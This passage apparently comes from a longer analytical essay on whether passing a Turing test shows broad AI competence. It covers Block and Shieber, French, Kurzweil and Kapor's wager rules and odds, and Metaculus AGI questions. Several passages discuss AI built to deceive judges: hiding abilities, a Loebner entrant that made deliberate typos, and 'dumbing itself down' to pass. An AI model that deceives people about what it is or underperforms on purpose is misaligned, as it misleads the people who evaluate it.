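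Typed chats are slower than speech, so these limits are better measured in words than in seconds. The typical interrogator in San Diego sent only about four messages. If each had ten words, that would be 40 words of questioning, which is below Shieber's limit for the densest imaginable memory but twice what the mile-wide store could handle. No actual computer comes close to either capacity. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and at 16 bits each they could hold a table covering about eight words of questioning. So Llama must have done something other than look up whole conversations when it won more than half of its games with a persona.

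A machine could also pass by luck, since even random typing would very rarely produce a sensible conversation. Shieber deals with this by repeating the test. If a machine can respond sensibly in only half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three-quarters of 1,000 conversations chosen at random is about one in 10^27.

### What the reply leaves open

Block had anticipated the objection about size, and roughly estimated that an hour's test would involve 10^1500 conversations. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case. He is right about definitions, but forecasters make predictions about machines that people could actually build, and Shieber's reply rules out the complete table as one of those.

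The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that there may be other physically possible ways to simulate intelligence without having it. Block suggested one, a smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would only need to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott thinks this greatly underestimates the problem. He argues that nobody has proposed a realistic way to shrink the table enough without solving hard problems about language and knowledge, and that a program that solved them would no longer be trivial.

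McDermott also doubts that the full table would be as stupid as a toaster. Programmers might build a working model of a mind, then use software to convert it into a table that gives the same replies. If the original model had thoughts, he sees no good reason to deny that the table has them too. This is a real problem for Block, but it concerns whether the machine thinks and doesn't affect which jobs it could do.

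For anyone interested in broad competence, the weakest part of Shieber's argument is the assumption that the test samples at random from all possible conversations. Real interrogators don't do this, and those in San Diego mostly made small talk and seldom tested knowledge or reasoning. A thousand such games could prove that a machine is good at small talk and still reveal very little about its knowledge of tax law. Passing a long test is strong evidence of general ability only if the interrogators ask about many different things.

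### Competent machines that fail

A test can also fail a machine that deserves to pass. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a man, and he wanted only success in the game, not failure, to count as evidence. The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argues that this problem makes the test almost useless.

French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets and bats would all fail, because the test detects only seagull-like flight. In French's view, the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence.

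French expected machines to fail on what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. The day before the test, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as hiding places, on a scale from 0 to 10. She then puts the same questions to both witnesses and decides that the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average is the human. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding in them, but people who have played in a pile of leaves make the connection at once. French thought a machine could match such ratings only if it had experienced the world as people do. Banning these questions wouldn't help, he argued, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations.

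An early challenge came from Peter Turney, who in 2001 described a program that rated such pairs by counting how often words occurred together in 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed on even simple examples because it ignored context and how the concepts were related. Today's language models do use context, and their success suggests that French overestimated how much a machine has to experience. In San Diego, questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine. The interrogators there hadn't polled anyone beforehand, so this is not quite French's test. But his scoring rule might even favour a language model, since a system trained on the writing of millions of people could come closer to the average rating than any one person does.

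His point about the seagull doesn't depend on that prediction. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford extend it to the aims of the whole field. Inventors once put beaks and feathered wings on their flying machines. Hayes and Ford say progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and worked separately on problems such as lift and stability. Aeroplanes now fly far faster than any bird but can't land on a branch. Hayes and Ford expected useful AI to be similarly uneven, "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others", and therefore easy to identify in a Turing test. To win, its designers would have to hide its best abilities and teach it to manage the judge's impressions, which would make it an "artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner Prize already made typing mistakes on purpose, then corrected them at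 human speed.

Hayes and Ford also complain that the game can detect only complete success and so can't measure progress. This is less convincing now that win rates in San Diego have ranged from about a fifth to almost three-quarters. Those rates are a good scale, but they measure how human a system seems, not how much it can do.

### Whether language brings other abilities with it

Some people think a machine that converses well would also be competent at much else, because conversation requires so many abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game and bad at everything else. To keep up a conversation with a curious interrogator, the machine would need memory, some arithmetic, the rules of common games and a rough idea of national politics, all of which have other uses.

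The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas has applied a version of this argument to language models. A model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the next word might be the answer to a sum, a move in a chess game or the diagnosis at the end of a case report. To predict well across all these texts, it has to pick up some of the abilities that went into writing them. On this view, a model that has mastered language already has general ability.

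Studies of people who have lost their language suggest that reasoning can survive without it. A severe stroke can cause global aphasia, which leaves a person hardly able to produce or understand a sentence. The neuroscientists Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley have pointed out that people with this condition can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what somebody else is thinking. Human reasoning evidently relies on brain systems that can keep working without the language system, so a machine that copied only the language system might be fluent but reason badly.

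This evidence is indirect because it shows that people can reason without language, whereas Agüera y Arcas's critics need a case of excellent language without reasoning. A language model also learns from text that people used their reasoning to write, so training may well give it some ability to reason. We can find out how much by testing each model on reasoning. A chat is a poor test because the witness can decline to answer, as Turing's imaginary witness did when asked for a sonnet, and because talking sensibly about payroll for ten minutes requires much less than running a payroll for a month.

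### A pass as a likelihood ratio

Most of this dispute is about how strongly a pass supports the claim that a machine is broadly competent. A likelihood ratio measures this as the probability that a broadly competent machine would pass, divided by the probability that a machine without broad competence would pass. A ratio of 1 means that a pass is no evidence either way. The odds that a machine is broadly competent, given that it passed, are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

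Block's machine would pass without understanding anything, so it raises a worry about the bottom of this fraction, the chance that a machine without understanding passes. Shieber's reply lowers that chance by showing that nobody could build the complete table. French, and Hayes and Ford, are concerned with the top, the chance that a competent machine passes, because such a machine may fail for lack of human habits.

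The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a new system a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) of being broadly competent before it takes any test. The short test is five minutes of small talk with casual judges. The long one is an adversarial Turing test in which skilled interrogators set varied problems for hours.

| Invented figures | Short casual test | Long adversarial test |
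|---|---|---|
| Chance that a broadly competent machine passes | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that a machine without broad competence passes | 40% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 30 |
| Probability of broad competence after a pass | 14% | 77% |
| Probability of broad competence after a failure | 7% | 7% |

Passing the short test changes the odds of broad competence from 1:9 to 1.5:9, so the probability rises only from 10% to 14%. Passing the long test changes the odds to 30:9, which raises the probability to 77%. The long test is much better evidence, even though a competent machine passes it half as often, because a machine without broad competence hardly ever passes it. Failing either test lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%, since most systems without broad competence fail and many competent ones do too.

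The result for the long test depends heavily on the 1% figure. If machines without broad competence passed 5% of the time, the ratio would fall from 30 to 6, and the probability of broad competence after a pass would fall from 77% to 40%. Two people could therefore agree that a machine had passed and still disagree about what it could do, because only one of them thought clever imitation was enough to pass.

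According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a pass should be more persuasive if the questioning is longer, the interrogators and other players are more skilled, and there are more sessions. More sessions help mainly by ruling out luck. GPT-4.5 won too many games with the persona for luck to explain it, but those games all relied on the same persona and mostly on the same kinds of question. Ten such wins are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence, and multiplying ten ratios of 1.5 to get about 58 would overstate their weight. If small talk can't distinguish a competent machine from a good mimic, playing more games of it won't help.

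## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 forecast and his wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The test they agreed on uses two-hour interviews, so passing it would be much stronger evidence of general ability than passing a test based on five minutes of small talk. Kurzweil also predicts AGI by 2029, his better-known forecast, but he has described what he expects by then in several different ways. The outcome of the bet, whoever wins, might not settle whether that forecast came true.

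### The rules

The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gives the full procedure.

A session of the test consists of at least three trials. In each trial, three judges try to tell one computer apart from three humans, called foils. Every judge spends two hours interviewing each of the four candidates by text message. That makes eight hours of interviews per judge and 24 per trial, or at least 72 per session.

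After the interviews, each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of its three ranks, equals or beats the median rank of at least two foils.

A three-person committee works out the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or send someone in their place, and together they choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. The committee picks the judges and the human foils, who must be strangers to one another. All the candidates, including the computer, try to seem as human as possible and may make up a life story.

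The committee also chooses how skilled the judges should be, and this could easily decide the bet. Three philosophers who have spent a month practising on chatbots would be much harder to fool than three of the San Diego undergraduates. The rules also require the judges and foils to be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even from outside the body. Taken literally, this helps the computer because it stops a judge from pasting the conversation into a detector such as GPTZero, which did far better than people on the San Diego transcripts.

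Kapor bet that no machine will have passed the Turing test "by 2029", which could mean before that year starts, but Kurzweil's rules give him until the end of 2029. Kurzweil can call for an earlier session if he raises the money for it, though the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029. He wins the bet if a machine passes in any session.

### Why a perfect imitator could fail

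The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the three judges in a trial give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 2 found Foil C the least human of the four. If they call C the machine and the computer a human, the computer has fooled two of the three judges and met the first condition. But it still fails the trial, because its median rank of 2 beats only Foil C's, and it needs to equal or beat the median ranks of two foils.

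If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the first condition is redundant, because any computer that fails it also fails the second. Such a computer would have the lowest rank from at least two judges and therefore a median rank of 1. Only one candidate in a trial can have a median that low, so the computer would rank below all three foils.

If the computer imitates people so well that the judges can find no difference, its rank among the four candidates depends on luck. If the judges all agree on the order, the computer is equally likely to come first, second, third or last. It passes if it comes first or second, so its chance of passing is 50%.

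If each judge ranks the candidates at random instead, the computer does slightly better because a tie counts in its favour. The two candidates with the highest medians always meet the rank condition. A third also meets it when the two middle medians are equal, which happens in 2 cases out of 9, and all four meet it when the lowest three are equal, which happens in 1 case out of 36. An average of 2.25 of the four candidates qualify, so each has a 56% chance. In these two cases, a perfect imitator would fail between 44% and 50% of its trials, and so would a real person in its place.

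Because luck plays such a large part in each trial, the method of combining trials matters a great deal, and the printed rules don't include one. The table shows the results of three possible methods for two machines in a session of three trials, assuming the trials are independent. One machine is the perfect imitator with random judges, and the other is a weaker machine that passes each trial 20% of the time.

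| The computer must pass | Perfect imitator | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| All three trials | 18% | 1% |
| At least two | 59% | 10% |
| At least one | 92% | 49% |

The strictest method would reject a perfect imitator more than four times in five, while the most lenient would pass a fairly poor one about half the time. Extra sessions also help the computer. If each session required passing two trials out of three, a perfect imitator would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of three sessions. Kurzweil and Kapor can still fix the gap, since the rules let them agree to change anything they find inconsistent or unfair.

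A machine could also do better than a perfect imitator by seeming more human than the human foils. GPT-4.5 did this in San Diego when it had a persona. If a machine still had that advantage after two hours of questions, it would usually rank above the foils and pass most of its trials.

### What the two men argued

Kurzweil defends the Turing test on the grounds that written language can express the whole of human thought, so a judge who is free to ask anything can test all of it by text. In *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, the record of his debate with the computer scientist David Gelernter, he points out that a machine that could only prove theorems and pick investments would fail, because passing also requires a command of human emotion.

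In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argues that people's bodies, senses and feelings shape what they remember and talk about. A computer has none of these, he says, so it couldn't fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked about experiences that depend on them.

Kapor's second argument was about where the computer would get its knowledge. Kurzweil proposed to feed it scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they learn, especially about physical sensation and emotion. A machine that had read a whole library might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it would still lack this unwritten knowledge.

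Kurzweil's *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) calls this last point the most compelling in Kapor's essay. He answered that machines would have bodies of their own, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people and watching them interact online. He agreed that handling emotion is the most complex thing people do, but expected engineers to work out how the brain does it. He thought the test measured only performance, so a machine had to be able to reflect on itself and build models of other people, whether or not it was conscious.

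Kurzweil then conceded that a computer has no human past and must invent one, and that even people find it harder to defend a made-up history than a real one. This made his side of the bet harder. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human, and wrote that this was what he was betting on.

Kapor's argument from unwritten knowledge has held up poorly so far. Language models learn largely from text, which he thought could never be enough, yet the San Diego interrogators did worst when they asked about things like human experience. People have evidently written enough about being cold or in love for a machine to sound convincing in a short chat. Ignorance was also a good sign that a San Diego witness was human, whereas Kapor had expected judges to catch a computer by what it didn't know.

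The San Diego results don't refute Kapor's argument, because none of the judges there fit his description of the judge. The rock climbers whom Segersven and Henttonen describe come closer, since the model couldn't talk to them convincingly about fear. The wager's two-hour interviews give a judge time to find a subject like that.

Events haven't followed Kurzweil's account either. In 2002 he expected future machines to copy the brain's methods. In a 2024 talk at the South by Southwest festival, he said that the brain is organised fairly differently from a large language model and that this hardly matters, according to Coconote's transcript, *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*. He now emphasised having enough connections and enough to learn from. He kept his 2029 date even though he had given up much of his explanation of how machines would reach human-level intelligence.

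### One date, several meanings

Kurzweil published the 2029 forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The publisher of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) summarises the two earlier books as predicting "human-level intelligence by 2029". In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Kurzweil described the 1999 prediction more narrowly, giving 2029 as the date when computers will pass the Turing test.

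For many years Kurzweil treated passing the Turing test and reaching human-level AI as the same event. In the debate with Gelernter he called the test "our exemplary assessment" of whether a machine had reached human levels of intelligence. In 2014 he rejected the University of Reading's announcement that Eugene Goostman had passed, but The Daily Dot reported that he still believed the test was the right way to assess human-level intelligence "with the right rules." If human-level AI means passing an imitation test, his forecast and his wager were about the same thing.

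By 2024 Kurzweil had separated the Turing test from AGI. In the festival talk he called the test "actually not that significant", because it only requires a computer to pass for a human being. He thought AGI, which he described as one computer that can do everything any human being can do, mattered much more. He expected both in 2029. A few months later, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalled that his 1999 prediction had been for "the Turing test and also AGI". Hardly anyone used the term AGI in 1999, so this is a later description of what he had meant.

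That same month, Kurzweil wrote to Gary Marcus, who predicts that AGI will not arrive by 2029, to deny that he had changed his position. In the email, which appears in Marcus's *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". He added that writing as well as the best human poets is a higher bar than AGI and might take longer.

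His next descriptions of AGI were more demanding. In a 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025), he said that a single AGI would match the experts in all fields at once. He also expected language models and related technology to match "the best human capability" by 2029, which sounds much like the standard he had placed above AGI a year earlier. In January 2026, on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he defined AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. According to a summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he considers the Turing test inadequate because a machine passes it by matching an ordinary person.

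Kurzweil has kept the same date for more than a quarter of a century, but the person he says the machine must match has changed from an ordinary person to an educated one to an expert in every field. He was already arguing in 2002 that a machine would have to be more intelligent than people to win the bet, so he may have had a very capable machine in mind all along and seen the Turing test as a convenient way to detect it. But this is hard to reconcile with his view in 2026 that the test is too easy. If only a machine that surpasses human intelligence can pass a proper Turing test, a pass should show much more than that the machine matches an ordinary person.

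### What would make 2029 right or wrong

The table takes the deadline as the end of 2029 throughout.

| What 2029 means | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| The wager (2002) | A computer meets both conditions in an official session | No computer does, whatever the reason |
| Acceptance that AI has passed the Turing test (2024 and 2025) | Practically everyone agrees that it has | Many informed people still dispute it |
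| Any cognitive task an educated person can do (2024) | One system can do all of them | Educated people can still do a cognitive task that the system can't |
| Expertise in thousands of fields (2026) | One system matches experts in thousands of fields and combines what it knows | It falls short of experts in too many fields, or can't connect one field with another |

A system could satisfy either of the last two meanings without the other. One system might match specialists in 5,000 fields, from patent law to soil chemistry, but be unable to reliably learn a colleague's filing system over a month of work. It would meet the 2026 definition but not the 2024 one, since an ordinary educated person can learn the filing system. Another might do everything that such a person can do but fall short of the specialists, so it would meet only the 2024 definition. Both would be broadly competent in some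 sense, but only one would fulfill Kurzweil's forecast, and which one would depend on the definition he was held to.

The second row is the hardest to check because Kurzweil has never expected a clear moment of success. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a passage from his earlier book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he makes up a news story in which scientists celebrate the first pass and a famous critic admits defeat, then says such coverage will almost certainly never appear. He expects a period of disputed claims instead. In the festival talk he said it might last two or three years, and he told TWiT about five, after which everybody would accept that machines had passed.

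He has applied the same standard to AGI. In the January 2026 interview, which TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes, he said people wouldn't be convinced in 2026 but "by 2029, I think everyone will accept it". This is a forecast about opinion, so it could fail even if the machines can do everything he expected, because critics are stubborn or keep raising the standard. It could also come true too easily, if people got used to calling chatbots intelligent and stopped asking what they can't do.

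Kurzweil gives no probabilities with his 2029 date, but he seems to mean it as the latest date by which he is confident the Turing test will have been passed, rather than as a median. Asked on Science Friday whether that might happen before 2029, he said it probably would, which puts his median earlier than 2029. His date therefore isn't directly comparable with the median from a survey.

He also points to his record, and told TWiT that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year. A score like this depends on who judges the vague predictions. The 2029 forecast has at least four meanings, so whoever judges it will have a lot of discretion.

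### Whether computing power supports the date

Kurzweil bases most of his predictions on a chart of how many calculations per second one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. The figure was 0.000007 in 1939 and had reached 135 billion when he spoke to Science Friday in 2024. He had estimated that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, and expected to reach that level in 2029.

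In the festival talk, Kurzweil put the doubling time at 1.4 years. If the trillion is per dollar, the unit on his chart, going from 135 billion to a trillion takes just under three doublings, or about four years, which gives 2028.

But Kurzweil has also used a much higher estimate. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he puts the human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second and compares this with what $1,000 buys. That works out at 20 trillion calculations per second per dollar, 20 times the other figure. At the same rate of growth, reaching it would take another six years, which would move the date to about 2034. That is a small shift for a twentyfold change in the estimate, which shows why he is so relaxed about the details, but it would take the date past the end of the bet in 2029.

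Kurzweil never based his argument on hardware alone. He told Edge that without the right software a fast computer would be just "an extremely fast calculator", and in the TWiT interview he called computing power a necessary capability. More computing power has made better language models possible, which supports his general view that machines would become much more capable by the late 2020s, but it doesn't support every version of the 2029 forecast equally.

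The argument fits AGI best when AGI means doing what an educated person can do. Kurzweil's thresholds are estimates of what one human being or one human brain does, so a machine that reached them would have about the resources of one person. They are much less informative about expertise in thousands of fields, because no brain has ever had that expertise, so we can't use one to estimate the computing it needs. It might take far more computing than one brain does, or only a little more if skills in different fields overlap heavily.

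Growth in computing supports the bet, which depends on imitation, even less directly than it supports the forecast of broad competence. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in San Diego without making the model any larger. Kurzweil told TWiT that a machine has to "dumb itself down" to pass and that it also needs a consistent personality, which he thought machines didn't quite have yet. More computing could help a machine keep an invented life story consistent for two hours, but it would also give the machine more speed and knowledge to hide. Passing therefore also requires someone to use that computing power to make the machine imitate a person convincingly.

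### The odds and the deception problem

On the forecasting website Metaculus, 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance at the end of October 2025, in response to Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were less confident. In July 2025 the price in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* implied a 60% chance. That market resolves only when the foundation announces a winner, so no other Turing test counts. In November 2025 two more markets on the same test stood at 52% and 55%, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

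The odds might be lower partly because the test rewards lying. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about Turing tests of similar difficulty, one user argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie well enough to pass, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter". Another doubts that building such a deceptive machine would be wise or easy, and thinks one of the two men will most likely concede without any test.

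This worry is reasonable, but a machine can enter without its developer's cooperation. Whoever calls for a session also chooses the computer, so Kurzweil could take an existing model and write a persona for it. Jones and Bergen needed only that for their short games. Two hours with a determined judge would probably take more preparation, but Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and anyone with enough hardware can train them further. Motivation may be the bigger obstacle, because the stake goes to charity and a team that spent months on a convincing fake human would be working mainly for the publicity.

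The odds on the bet therefore combine several probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that AI will be good enough by 2029, an 80% chance that somebody then prepares it properly, and a 75% chance that it then gets past the judges and the ranking. The product is 54%, close to the Manifold prices. A trader could pay that price and still be nearly certain that AI will be good enough by 2029.

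The Metaculus figure of 85% is harder to explain this way, because even a perfect imitator has only a 59% chance in a single session if it must pass two of three trials and the judges rank at random. Forecasters must be counting on several sessions, a lenient way of combining trials, a machine that seems more human than the foils, or a concession from Kapor. It is also possible that few of them have worked through the ranking rule.

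Kapor could win for reasons unrelated to his essay. The judges might identify the computer because it knows too much, or the committee might have only a poorly prepared model to test. The first would still be a fair win, as another commenter on Manifold argues, because Kapor wrote about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely, not just to be clever. But that win wouldn't support his claim that a machine needs a body and human experience to talk like a person.

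## Metaculus questions that combine a Turing test with other tasks

Kurzweil and Kapor's bet depends on a single imitation test, but two often-quoted AGI forecasts are about when one system will pass a Turing test and also do several other tasks, such as exploring an Atari game or building a model car. Both come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can give probabilities for future events. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, which encourages them to update their forecasts when something changes, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. It combines the forecasts into a "community prediction" that gives some users more weight than others, according to AI Impacts. Headlines about Metaculus's AGI forecasts usually give the median date from one of these predictions.

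### The "weakly general" question

The easier of the two questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It has four requirements, all meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for text conversation that no program ever won.
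- It gets at least 90% on a good set of Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800.
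- It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the screen and the standard controls, after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all four tasks. Separate programs bundled together wouldn't count, and the system should be able to explain an exam answer or describe what it is doing in the game.

Current models can almost certainly pass the two written tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics. The Winograd schemas took models longer than people sometimes say. On Winogrande, a large and fairly hard set, OpenAI reported about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, although the business professor Ethan Mollick credits GPT-3 with passing the schemas, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. Models have improved so much since then that 90% should be easy, though companies now prefer to publish results on harder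 tests.

Mollick thinks the Atari game is the only one of the four tasks left. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) instead calls the Turing test the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the machine fail. The San Diego results don't settle the disagreement, because Metaculus' administrators interpret the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and undergraduates asking about each other's day don't meet that standard. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise a replacement.

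It is also hard to judge how well current AI would do at the game. In 2018 OpenAI trained a specialised program that sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't do anything else. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it, citing the game and the rule that one system must do everything. General models have since become good at unfamiliar games. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels in a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Those games let the player stop and think, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* is full of jumps that need good timing. A current model might well manage it, but success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that it would.

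### The "general AI" question

Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also has four requirements, but they only have to be possible for "at least some humans", which allows much harder tasks.

One task is a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Judges and participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges ask difficult questions chosen to favour the humans. The wording on Metaculus is a little odd, since the system must pass "reliably" but a single demonstration is enough if the administrators consider the test well designed. The question sets no fixed pass mark.

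The robotics requirement is more unusual. The system has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable hardware and instructions written for people. General-purpose models have improved quickly at controlling robots, but from a low base. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes tests in which Anthropic asked its Claude models to operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks at all, and people working with its help took 181 minutes. By May 2026 Opus 4.7 did all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. It failed to reposition a ball, which is much easier than fitting together the small parts of a model car.

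The other two requirements are written tests by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues. The system must average 90% on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy, and score at least 75% in each subject. Leading models reached the 90% average by the end of 2024. The 75% minimum is harder to apply because some of the official answers are wrong. Researchers led by Aryo Gema found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in 2024, so a system that knew virology perfectly could score below 75%.

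On the programming test, the system must solve 90% of a collection of job-interview problems on its first attempt, passing every check. Today's models do much harder programming, but the results AGI Society lists for Astra are on newer tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, and companies have little reason to run old ones.

### Missing abilities and missing tests

An unresolved question can mean that no system is good enough, or just that nobody has run the test. The two questions contain examples of both.

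| Requirement | Can a system do it by late 2026? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner-style Turing test | Unknown | A test with informed judges |
| Winograd schemas | Almost certainly | At most a published score |
| SAT mathematics | Yes | Nothing important |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Unknown, but plausible | A demonstration by a general system |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Unknown | The test itself |
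| Model car | Probably not | The ability, and then a demonstration |
| Questions in 57 subjects | Yes on average | A score of 75% in every subject, despite faulty answers |
| Interview programming | Almost certainly | A recent score |

The Atari game and the Turing test are therefore the most likely obstacles to resolving the weakly general question. For the general question, the most likely obstacles are the model car and the longer Turing test, and only the car seems to reflect a clear lack of ability. In September 2026, AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. Its entry for the imitation game relied on results from earlier GPT models.

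The questions can resolve without anyone running every test. According to Metaculus (2023), a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it meets the criteria can be enough. If people dispute that statement, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Manifold's copy of the general question's rules includes the same routes to resolution. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI in September 2026, "I do think we're there", but he didn't name a definition, so he was not claiming that a system had met the questions' criteria, such as those involving model cars or Atari games.

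Both questions also resolve to the date when the successful system was first publicly described, even if the proof comes later. If a company announced a model in November 2026 and judges tested it in 2028, the answer would be November 2026. A delay in testing would probably still delay the date, because organisers in 2028 would want to test the newest model. They might also be unable to get the old one, as happened to Jones and Bergen with GPT-4.5.

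### A Turing test with expert judges

Barnett also wrote a question about imitation alone, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means that the machine talks with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that all of them are honestly trying to stop the machine from passing.

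The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With ten judges and five human participants, for example, it passes if five judges each rate it as more human than at least one participant, even if the other five judges all correctly identify it as the machine.

The number of people taking part makes a surprising difference, because the 20% has to be rounded up to a whole person.

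| Human participants | People the machine must outrank | Chance that a random ranking counts for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 6 | 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% |

If ten judges could find no difference between a perfect imitator and five people, and each ranked all six independently at random, the imitator would pass 99.8% of the time. Under Kurzweil and Kapor's ranking rule, a perfect imitator would pass no more than about 56% of individual trials. A detectably artificial machine would still pass 83% of the time if each judge had a 40% chance of ranking it last, compared with 17% by guessing.

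This test has a lenient passing score but very strict conditions. GPT-4.5 with its persona would easily have met the score in the San Diego study, but it met none of the three conditions. In October 2025, the median forecast for a pass was 10 May 2029, based on 175 forecasters, while the general AI question had about ten times as many.

### When every part has to succeed

A question with several requirements can't resolve before a system has met the last of them. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the dates on which AI first meets three requirements, the earliest possible date for all three is

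T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃)

A single system has to meet all the requirements, which may happen later than the date when the last of them is first met. Ignoring that complication, suppose a forecaster gives chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 that AI will meet the three requirements by 2030. If they are independent, the forecaster's chance for all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34, which is unlikely even though each requirement is likely to be met on its own.

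The answer changes if the requirements depend on each other. If meeting the hardest one always means meeting the other two, the joint chance is 0.6. That is the highest it can be, because meeting all three can't be more likely than meeting the hardest. At the other extreme, if no two failures ever occur together, the chances of failure (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) add up to 0.9, leaving a 0.1 chance of meeting all three.

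The same effect moves the median date. These figures are invented, except that the 2030 row uses the chances above.

| By the end of | Programming | Turing test | Model car | All three, if independent | All three, if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 34% | 60% |
| 2032 | 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% | 75% |
| 2034 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 73% | 85% |

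The model car task has the latest median of the three, around the end of 2029. If the requirements are perfectly correlated, the whole question has the same median. If they are independent, the joint median is around the middle of 2032, two and a half years later, even though the forecasts for the individual tasks are unchanged.

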